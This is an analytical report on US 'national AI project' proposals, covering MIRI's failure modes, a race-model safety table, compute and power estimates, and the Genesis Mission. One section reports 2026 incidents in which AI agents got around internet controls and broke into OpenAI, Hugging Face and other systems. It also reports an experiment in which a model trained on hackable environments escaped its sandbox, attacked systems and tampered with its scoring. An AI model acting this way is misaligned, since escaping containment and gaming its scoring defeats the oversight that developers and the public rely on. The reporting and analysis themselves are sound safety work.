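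### The "US National Project"

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025 by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, examines a "US National Project" that follows plans described by Aschenbrenner and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. The government starts by helping companies with security and restricting exports. It then takes control of AI development, perhaps by nationalizing companies or partnering with them, and absorbs or blocks other projects. The project uses AI to do AI research until it reaches superintelligence, and the United States uses the resulting advantage to stop every rival.

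Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail, roughly in the order they would arise:

1. The American lead is too small, and China overtakes.
2. Dangerous AI spreads to terrorists or hostile states.
3. The project provokes sabotage or war, for example after a Russian nuclear threat.
4. Progress stalls because it needs more computing power than the United States owns, or because current methods don't reach human-level AI.
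5. The AI is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers didn't intend, and people lose control of it.
6. Superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive advantage, perhaps because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or officials are so afraid of abuse that they don't use it at all.

Efforts to avoid the first and fifth failures conflict, because a project that hurries to stay ahead of China has less time to find out what its AI is trying to do. Barnett and Scher write that misalignment could happen because controlling advanced AI is too hard, or because it is fairly easy but people rush and fail anyway. More testing time would help most in the second case. They argue that people have to move slowly both to notice problems and to solve them, and that racing "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems".

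*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of losing control as equally high for a national project and for lightly regulated companies, and doesn't claim that a government would be more careless. It rates the risk of misuse as lower for a national project, since fewer people could get hold of the AI, but the risks of war and lasting tyranny as higher. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers rather than estimates from data.

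Barnett and Scher prefer an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to detect and stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without agreeing to use it, and it would also help against terrorists. Barnett and Scher would use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades, because they expect superintelligence built soon to escape human control by default and think making it safe could take that long. They admit that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, that a halt would delay the benefits of AI and that an authoritarian government might abuse the switch.

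Their conclusion depends heavily on how long the safety work takes. No plausible American lead is long enough for 20 years of work, but a project with a two-year lead could complete one year of it and still finish first. An Off Switch would also need the kind of inspections that made Katzke and Futerman's treaty difficult.

Barnett and Scher suggest that a national project could switch to working on ways to enforce a halt. Stopping American development would be simpler with fewer developers. But the people running the project might have to give up their power, so Barnett and Scher advise deciding in advance who could order the switch and which warning signs would trigger it.

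### When one project could afford to test

Supporters of a single project reply that it would end the race between American companies, which may be the closest race. They say the project could then use its lead to make time for testing, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Barnett and Scher agree that centralizing the work could lengthen that lead.

The formula *s* = Δ/*e* shows when the reply works. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning can apply to each rival separately. A leader's safety level then can't exceed the smallest value of Δ/*e* among its rivals. As an invented example, suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of the next one, which has an enmity of 0.5 towards it. China has an enmity of 0.8, and its distance from the lead varies.

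| Situation | Limit set by the next American company | Limit set by China | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, China 0.4 behind | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One project, China 0.4 behind | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate companies, China 0.16 behind | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One project, China 0.16 behind | None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One project, China 0.16 behind and its enmity raised to 1 | None | 0.16 | 0.16 |

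When China is far behind, merging the companies cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 percent. When China is close, merging them doesn't reduce the risk, because competition from China already limits how careful the leader can be. If Chinese leaders also see a government project as a bid to dominate them, they become more hostile, and the project ends up less safe than the companies were.

A merger that pooled chips and researchers well enough to double the lead from 0.16 to 0.32 would allow a safety level of 0.32, even at the higher enmity. A merger that slowed the work, or a theft that closed the gap, would reduce both the lead and the safety level it allows. So the supporters' reply is sound only if the project adds more to the American lead than to Chinese hostility.

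As with Aschenbrenner's plan, the project would also have to know the size of its lead and be willing to give it up by slowing down. This version of the model assumes both, because every team knows the others' capabilities and none gains by finishing earlier than it needs to.

### The accidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) reached outside computers without permission during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests that July in which the company reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they also got into four other services,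 which it didn't name.

OpenAI had early warnings. An internal team saw an agent using forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They repaired the damaged service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company later concluded that its improved monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

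Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests that an outside organization had set up wrongly. The models had been told they had no internet access, and the company's early findings suggest that they explained away signs that the systems were real. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model that was allowed to use the internet took unauthorized actions on it. Rep. Casar's office wrote to the company that the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

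These failures were in the kinds of checks that managers can cut without anyone noticing: monitoring internal work, following up odd results and inspecting training tasks. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

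Anthropic tested how much such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training did not behave as badly, nor did several of the company's public models. The experiment is the most direct evidence that skipping a tedious check can produce an AI that attacks other systems, although it used an unusual concentration of flawed tasks and the company ran it on its own model.

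It is less clear that competition caused the companies to skip anything. Neither company blames a rival in its account. OpenAI points to gaps in its monitoring and in how it passed on warnings, and a developer with no competitors could have made the same mistakes. Still, a company that produces training tasks faster than it can check them is behaving as critics of racing would expect.

### What the companies stopped, and what they didn't

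In April, before anyone had noticed the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10 percent of the environments it was using and returned them to use only after repairs. In the summer it paused its outside cyber tests, and it also paused its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research. When it slowed work on Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

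In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Reuters reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access.

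In the race model, a leader gives up less speed for safety when its nearest rival is closer. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, yet each held back some work for weeks, so the model may be too pessimistic about companies, at least over short periods. Unlike the teams in the model, they had a warning before any catastrophe. They also had customers to reassure and members of Congress asking questions. And because both paused some work that summer, neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have if it had paused alone.

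But the pauses were narrow. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the August pause. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described to reporters "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the sector and to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong. Fortune quotes a commentator, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped the companies would act before any loss of control next time.

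Anthropic then came closer to doing that on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. He said no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research continued, and Anthropic could afford to wait because it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Amodei said voluntary measures weren't enough and that only a law could make every company comply.

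### Why a state programme might behave differently

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own dates and could move them. The head of a national project would answer to a president and a Congress that had paid for it to beat China, and would have to explain any delay as a loss to China. OpenAI and Anthropic may dislike losing to each other, but neither regards the other's success as a national defeat. In the race model, this greater enmity alone would lead a government project to take more risk than a company with the same lead.

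The companies also learned from each other's disclosures. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, and found incidents it had missed for months. A single project would have no domestic competitor whose disclosures could prompt such a review.

A state programme could also be more careful than a company. It wouldn't need sales, it could pay for as much monitoring as its engineers wanted, and, unlike any company, it could order every American developer to wait while those engineers fixed a fault. The nearest precedent, the wartime Manhattan Project, is a poor basis for predicting how a government would test AI. Groves cut out the pilot plants to save time, but he was building factories during a world war, and this is only one project from the 1940s.

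The pauses of 2026 therefore can't settle the matter. OpenAI now expects its staff to halt an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Nobody has yet seen whether an official with orders to reach AGI before China would follow such a rule, especially if intelligence reports put China only weeks behind.

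## How much computing power a national project could gather: the estimate of July 2025

A national project could have time for more testing if it had a longer lead, and one way to get that lead is to put most of the country's AI chips under one management. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that pooling chips this way would let a US project carry out a single training run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the compute of the largest known run when they wrote, and nearly 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

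The research group Epoch AI published the estimate, by Berg and Ho, in July 2025. To concentrate on the physical limits, they assumed that the US government would start a national project, pool the companies' chips and have plenty of money and political support. They weren't recommending or predicting such a project.

### From dollars to FLOP

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP a year, a share equal to about $122 billion in 2025. Berg and Ho put the Apollo programme's peak at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Levin and Maas had put it at 0.4 percent, but Berg and Ho counted all of NASA's spending. For their estimate, Berg and Ho assumed the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years.

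The July 2025 estimate assumes that 80 percent of the money goes to hardware. At the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, a dollar bought 2.2e10 FLOP per second, and the estimate assumes it would buy 30 percent more each year. Three years of spending would therefore buy as much computing power as $779 billion would at first-year prices.

Chips work about twice as fast if they calculate with less precise numbers (8 bits instead of 16), so Berg and Ho doubled the total. But chips also spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Berg and Ho assumed that they would do 40 percent of the calculations they could do at top speed, a share that engineers call utilization. For a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the sum is:

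0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The arithmetic is right. Spending at the Manhattan Project's level would give half as much, about 6e28.

Berg and Ho then made a second estimate by counting chips. They extrapolated Nvidia's sales and took the American share, allowing for older chips wearing out. They estimated that the United States had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware in 2025 and would add about $230 billion a year. Together this would equal 27 million H100s. They write that such a stock could do 3e29 FLOP in 100 days, but the speed and utilization they used before give about 1.9e29. The headline figure of 2e29 fits the lower result, so the error has little effect on it.

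### New chips and other people's chips

The second method's $230 billion a year is a forecast of what American companies would spend on chips without a national project. It is close to the first method's $244 billion because private spending was already heading toward Apollo's share of GDP. In the second method, the government therefore collects chips that companies have already bought and adds none of its own. It needs all the Nvidia AI chips in the country for 100 days, including those used to answer customers' questions. The main chips left out are Google's own.

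A government that spent $244 billion a year on top of private spending wouldn't get twice as many chips by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years and that building a new one takes four to five years. Until new capacity is ready, extra money mostly raises prices and takes chips from other buyers. Supply was already tight in 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent.

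Berg and Ho estimate that merging the existing machines would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. Training compute grows by about that much in a year, so they estimate that merging alone would gain about one year. They put the whole project about two years ahead of schedule. Since spending in the second method follows the trend, the other year would have to come mostly from giving one training run a much larger share of the chips than companies do. According to Epoch AI, AI developers split their computing power roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for users.

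Figures from 2026 support the multiple of four or five only for a very broad merger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100 chips was operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them. If half the world's total was in the United States, a project that took every chip in the country would have had nearly five times as much computing power as OpenAI.

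Merging OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would only have doubled OpenAI's compute, equal to about half a year of growth, because the three together had fewer than 4 million chips. Adding Google's and Meta's AI laboratories would have raised the total to about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. To gain the full year of growth, the government would also have had to take chips from cloud customers and from the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, and many of those chips are under long contracts.

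Merging companies' computing power would bring only a one-time gain, and that gain may be shrinking. OpenAI and Anthropic have been buying computing power faster than the industry as a whole, so a merger would add less to what they have each year. Companies also pool chips without the government's help. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

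### The 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average, and concluded that chips would run short before power did. Their footnote lists the inputs: a server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip; cooling and other overhead add 10 percent; and hardware becomes 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. They also apply the 40 percent utilization to the power.

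| Step | Power needed |
|---|---|
| 27 million chips at 1,275 watts each | 34.4 GW |
| With 10 percent overhead | 37.9 GW |
| After efficiency gains in newer chips | 18.5 GW |
| After multiplying by 40 percent utilization | 7.4 GW |

Efficiency gains cut the estimated power roughly in half. Gains of 40 percent a year would do that in two years, so the reduction is reasonable for a stock of chips bought mostly in 2026 and 2027.

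The last step isn't sound. Utilization measures a chip's calculations as a share of its maximum, and a chip waiting for data still uses most of its power. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) describes training a language model on 128 H100s and then on up to 2,048. Each chip's output fell by 37 percent, but its power use fell by only 6 percent, from 658 to 620 watts.

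Measurements of whole servers also show a much smaller discount. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk et al., 2024) found that an eight-chip H100 server typically drew 7.9 kilowatts while training a language model and 1.9 kilowatts when idle. Its official rating is 10.2 kilowatts, the figure Berg and Ho used. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) added data from larger systems, including 64 servers training a model the size of GPT-3, and concluded that even heavy workloads average no more than about 76 percent of the rating.

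Replacing 40 percent with 76 percent gives about 14 gigawatts, nearly twice Berg and Ho's figure. Even that may be low, because a power supply has to cover the peaks as well as the average. The formula for a cluster's peak power in Epoch AI's *Estimation* does not discount for utilization. Epoch AI's later work also allows 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overhead at peak, which would raise the 14 gigawatts to between 15 and 18.

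OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas Berg and Ho's total works out to 274 watts. Two years of efficiency gains would lower OpenAI's figure only to about 570 watts.

The July 2025 estimate's plan for supplying power no longer works as written, because the project would need 14 gigawatts rather than 7.4. The plan relied on new gas-fired plants that companies intended to switch on in 2027, which would supply only 8.8 gigawatts. It also suggested expanding one of two large sites, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, by taking power from nearby plants. The estimate put the share taken at about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. The corrected shares are about 7 percent for Texas and 20 percent for Pennsylvania, where people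 would notice the loss.

The error doesn't change the estimate of 2e29 FLOP, and a project could avoid much of the problem by using several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) reports that engineers have synchronized data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. But the cables between such sites would be easy to attack, as the Harrises' specialists warned. A project would have trouble getting both the largest possible run and the tightest security by the end of 2027.

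### What companies spent by the end of 2026

The Apollo comparison now looks modest beside private spending. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the plans that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta gave investors in October and gets $720 to $740 billion in capital spending for the year. Quartz (2026) gives totals of $413 billion for 2025 and $224 billion for 2024. The table divides each figure by about $30.5 trillion, the 2025 GDP implied by Berg and Ho's figures.

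| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% |
| Four companies, 2024 | 0.7% |
| Four companies, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Four companies, 2026 (planned) | 2.4% |

Some of this money goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud computing or buildings abroad, so the shares overstate American spending on AI. Even if a third of it were unrelated to AI in the United States, the four companies would still be spending twice Apollo's share. They passed Apollo's share in 2025, the year Berg and Ho used Apollo as their measure of a national effort.

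The number of chips has also grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, and Epoch AI expected the total to roughly triple again in 2026. If half go to the United States, the country will have about 30 million by the end of 2026, whereas Berg and Ho projected 27 million a year later. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts every maker's chips, while Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's.

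Single sites are much further behind. The largest, according to the November edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), is one that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. It has overtaken Colossus 2. The largest site under construction should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Running all 27 million chips in one place would take more than five times that much power, or about three times by Berg and Ho's lower power figure. The record for a single site has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and at that pace a site would be big enough for all the chips in late 2029.

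Nobody outside the companies knows how large their training runs have become. The largest run Berg and Ho could cite was xAI's for Grok 3, at about 4e26 FLOP in early 2025, and Epoch AI says it has had little data on closed models since then. If the largest runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, they would have reached roughly 5e27 FLOP by November 2026 and would pass 2e29 around the middle of 2029. A national project that met Berg and Ho's schedule would still be about a year and a half ahead of that trend.

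### What a state could still add

Money is now the least useful thing the government could offer. Fitzgerald reports that when Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, it blamed other companies for delivering data centre capacity late, a problem government money couldn't have fixed. The government hasn't offered anything like Apollo's budget anyway, since the Genesis Mission began with no new money.

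That could change if investors lose patience. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that the four companies and Oracle had spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a November survey of fund managers, 52 percent expected at least one of the big data centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. If private spending fell sharply, public money could keep the construction going.

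The government could speed up permits and power supply. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and Epoch AI expects a very large power plant to take two to three years to build even when developers are in a hurry. A president could remove some of that delay by exempting sites from review and using priority orders for turbines and transformers. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, so data centres can go up quickly when the chips and power are available. Priority orders can't make a factory produce more chips, though, and merging laboratories only moves computing power from other users to one team.

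More compute also might not bring AGI proportionally sooner. Model performance tends to improve by a similar amount each time developers multiply compute by the same factor, so five times the compute does not bring five times the progress. Some of the added compute would be wasted too. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) calculates that chips in a three-month run spend much more time waiting for data once the run exceeds about 1e28 FLOP. Berg and Ho's run is 20 times larger, and if utilization fell from 40 to 20 percent, the 27 million chips would perform only about 9e28 FLOP. The 1e28 limit assumes 2024 technology, and larger batches of training data or differently shaped models could raise it.

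Large training runs require preparation as well as chips. Berg and Ho point out that developers normally try out their methods at intermediate sizes first, which takes time. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more human effort to train than expected. A project that jumped from 4e26 to 2e29 FLOP in under three years would have to rush those trials or skip some.

AGI may depend more on ideas than on one enormous training run. DeepSeek trained its models with about a tenth of the compute that similar American models needed, according to EPRI. Developers find such improvements by experimenting, and Epoch AI estimates that they use many times as much compute on experiments and failed attempts as on final training runs. A project that used every chip for a single run would have none left for experiments until the 100 days were over.

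## The Genesis Mission: what the government built under the Manhattan Project name, 2025 to 2026

Land and electricity were among the few useful things the government could still offer AI companies, and in 2025 the Department of Energy offered both under the Manhattan Project name. In late February Chris Wright, who had been energy secretary for three weeks, stood outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos and called AI the next Manhattan Project, according to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. On 28 February he called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, also a wartime site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* presents the phrase as a comparison of urgency. The event itself only launched a joint session for more than 1,000 of the department's scientists and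 OpenAI employees, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).

In April the department asked companies for ideas about building AI data centres at 16 federal sites, including Los Alamos. It wanted operations to begin by the end of 2027 and offered faster permits for nuclear and other power plants, as Axios reported in *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025). In July it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Wright called this a step to "accelerate the next Manhattan Project".

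The department invited bids for Idaho and Oak Ridge that September. Companies would build and power the data centres, and the department expected private investors to fund them, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (Department of Energy, 2025). The government would mainly lease out the land, whereas the Treasury had paid for the wartime plants.

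### The executive order of November 2025

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national effort to apply AI to scientific discovery. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The same day, the Department of Energy announced a more specific goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025). That would require growth of about 7 percent a year, but there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity and impact.

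The centre of the mission is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratories. If a team wanted a stronger magnet, for example, a model trained on decades of federal data about materials would suggest candidates. AI agents would test these in simulations on a supercomputer, and a robotic laboratory would make and measure the best ones. The measurements would then go back into the model for another round. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, calls this a "closed-loop system".

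The order gives the energy secretary a series of deadlines, counted in days from the signing. The dates below follow from that count.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing power available from government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
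| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first yearly report |

The secretary's powers are mostly over his own department, where he can set priorities for the mission and make the laboratories share a single secure platform. The president's science adviser leads the overall mission and coordinates the other agencies, which take part only as far as existing law and their budgets allow. Since only Congress can appropriate money, the order repeatedly makes its tasks "subject to available appropriations".

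Companies join by agreement. The secretary has to write standard contracts for sharing data and models, vet outside users, and set rules on who owns and may sell what the mission produces, including inventions from experiments run by AI. Nothing in the executive order lets him take a company's chips or make a company accept a government purchase order. The executive order doesn't mention AGI or the Defense Production Act.

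### Projects and money by late 2026

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges in fields such as fusion, critical minerals, biotechnology and microelectronics (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*, 2026). The list had grown to 33 by July, when other agencies joined. One of the new challenges was to speed up the design of weapons components, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

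On 22 July the department selected its first 278 research projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The teams also get access to supercomputers and to models from partner companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department could still cancel during negotiations. The department had made $293 million available for this round, as MeriTalk reported in *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

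In October the department awarded a further $159 million to 12 larger projects, about $13 million each, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), a team led by Fermilab, a physics laboratory, wants to cut parts of chip design from months to minutes. Another, at Northeastern University, is building an assistant to tune a machine that separates rare isotopes, which could save hundreds of hours of research time a year.

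These are targets, and the first year's achievements were mostly groundwork, judging by FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The department had unveiled its platform, chosen teams and prepared hundreds of datasets for AI. Gil said a huge amount of work on data remained and scientific instruments still needed upgrading. The president's yearly report has to list measurable scientific advances, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

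The mission's money comes from several places, and the sums can't simply be added together:

- **Congress.** The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November the department was still running on the previous year's funding levels, under a stopgap law that expired on 11 December.
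- **Federal agencies.** About 15 agencies have promised more than $5 billion between them. The Pentagon expected to provide over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. Some of the agencies' contribution takes the form of datasets and research facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).
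- **Companies.** Industry has promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help. The donors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). A consortium of partner organizations grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November.
- **Japan.** The first foreign partner agreed to a $1 billion programme with the United States. Each government is to provide $500 million over five years, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ công bố danh mục 278 dự án đầu tiên*, a Vietnamese news report.

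Even if the agencies spent the $5 billion in a single year, that would be about 6 percent of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas estimated for a sprint on the wartime scale, and less than 1 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

It is also uncertain how much of the federal money is new. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting funds from other research to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The suspicion is understandable, since a department that starts 297 projects on a roughly flat budget has to find money for them elsewhere in that budget.

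### Genesis and the commission's AGI programme

The commission of November 2024 and the White House a year later both invoked the Manhattan Project, but they described quite different programmes.

| | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI, in a race | Faster scientific discovery with AI |
| Money | Multiyear contracts, with no budget named | Yearly appropriations, agency commitments and company donations |
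| Priority powers | A DX rating for AI supplies | None in the order |
| Secrecy | Not specified | Public lists of projects, with some classified work |
| Ownership of models | Not specified | Companies lend access to their models; agreements decide who owns new inventions |

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, is responsible for classified AI development, according to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of the rest of the mission is ordinary research whose subjects and leaders are public. In August 2026 the department even invited applications for a "Genesis Open Models Initiative", according to the announcements on its own page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

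Genesis is not a national AGI project if AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The order calls for models specialized in fields of science, and none of the funded projects described above is an attempt to train a general model stronger than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The department uses those companies' general models instead. Gil told FedScoop early in 2026 that people overlook that "it's AI for something", meaning science and engineering (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, FedScoop). Among the designs people call a "Manhattan Project", Genesis is closest to the mildest, which is public funding and contracts. Consortium members contribute tools and credits but don't merge their research or give up control of it.

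The answer is less clear by Aschenbrenner's narrower standard, a system that can do an AI researcher's job. Gil wants AI systems that form hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyse the results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). A system that did all this well in every science, including computer science, would meet that standard. The order also mentions "dramatic acceleration in AI development" among its purposes. So Genesis could contribute to AGI, and outsiders can't tell what the classified part is doing, but AGI is not its stated goal.

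The department's change of vocabulary can mislead people. In July 2026 it described the projects as "AI-driven". The US government then adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, and in October the department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science". The awards went to a fusion simulator, a search for better enzymes and similar work, none of which is superintelligence in the usual sense.

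### Gibbons on who decides

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the national security publication War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites the commission's recommendation and Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" as examples of a comparison that has prevailed over dozens of others, and examines what nuclear analogies imply about command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project itself. She thinks the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme is meant to take as little time as possible, so anyone who accepts her conclusion has a reason to be wary of the Manhattan Project name.

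She first describes where the analogy holds for command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier developer can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many people are uneasy about leaving either decision to one person, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

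The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for how AI causes harm. A nuclear weapon kills when someone launches it, while a released model does harm later, when users apply it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve. Manhattan Project leaders never had to decide whether to do that, and it may be the most important decision about AI. Genesis leaves it to the companies, since the government has only arranged to use their models.

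A merged government laboratory would move the decision to the president or the laboratory's director without solving the problem Gibbons describes. Either one would decide alone unless Congress required more people to agree.

### Tooze on private finance

In a Financial Times column on 2 October 2026, Adam Tooze, a contributing editor of the paper, objected to the White House linking Genesis to the Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization*, his summary of the column, Tooze (2026) says that people who turn to history in frightening times usually pick a story with a tacitly reassuring ending. The Manhattan Project is such a story for Americans because brilliant scientists helped win a war against fascism, though people who invoke it talk less about Hiroshima.

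His main argument is about money. The wartime project was government industrial policy run by experts, and it began an era of large, publicly funded science. That is the system which, Tooze says, the Trump administration and Elon Musk strongly oppose. AI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research budgets were shifting from the state to companies. The technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, but the cost of the race to AGI has since made them turn to Wall Street. He writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive the technology. (Junk bonds are high-interest loans to risky borrowers.)

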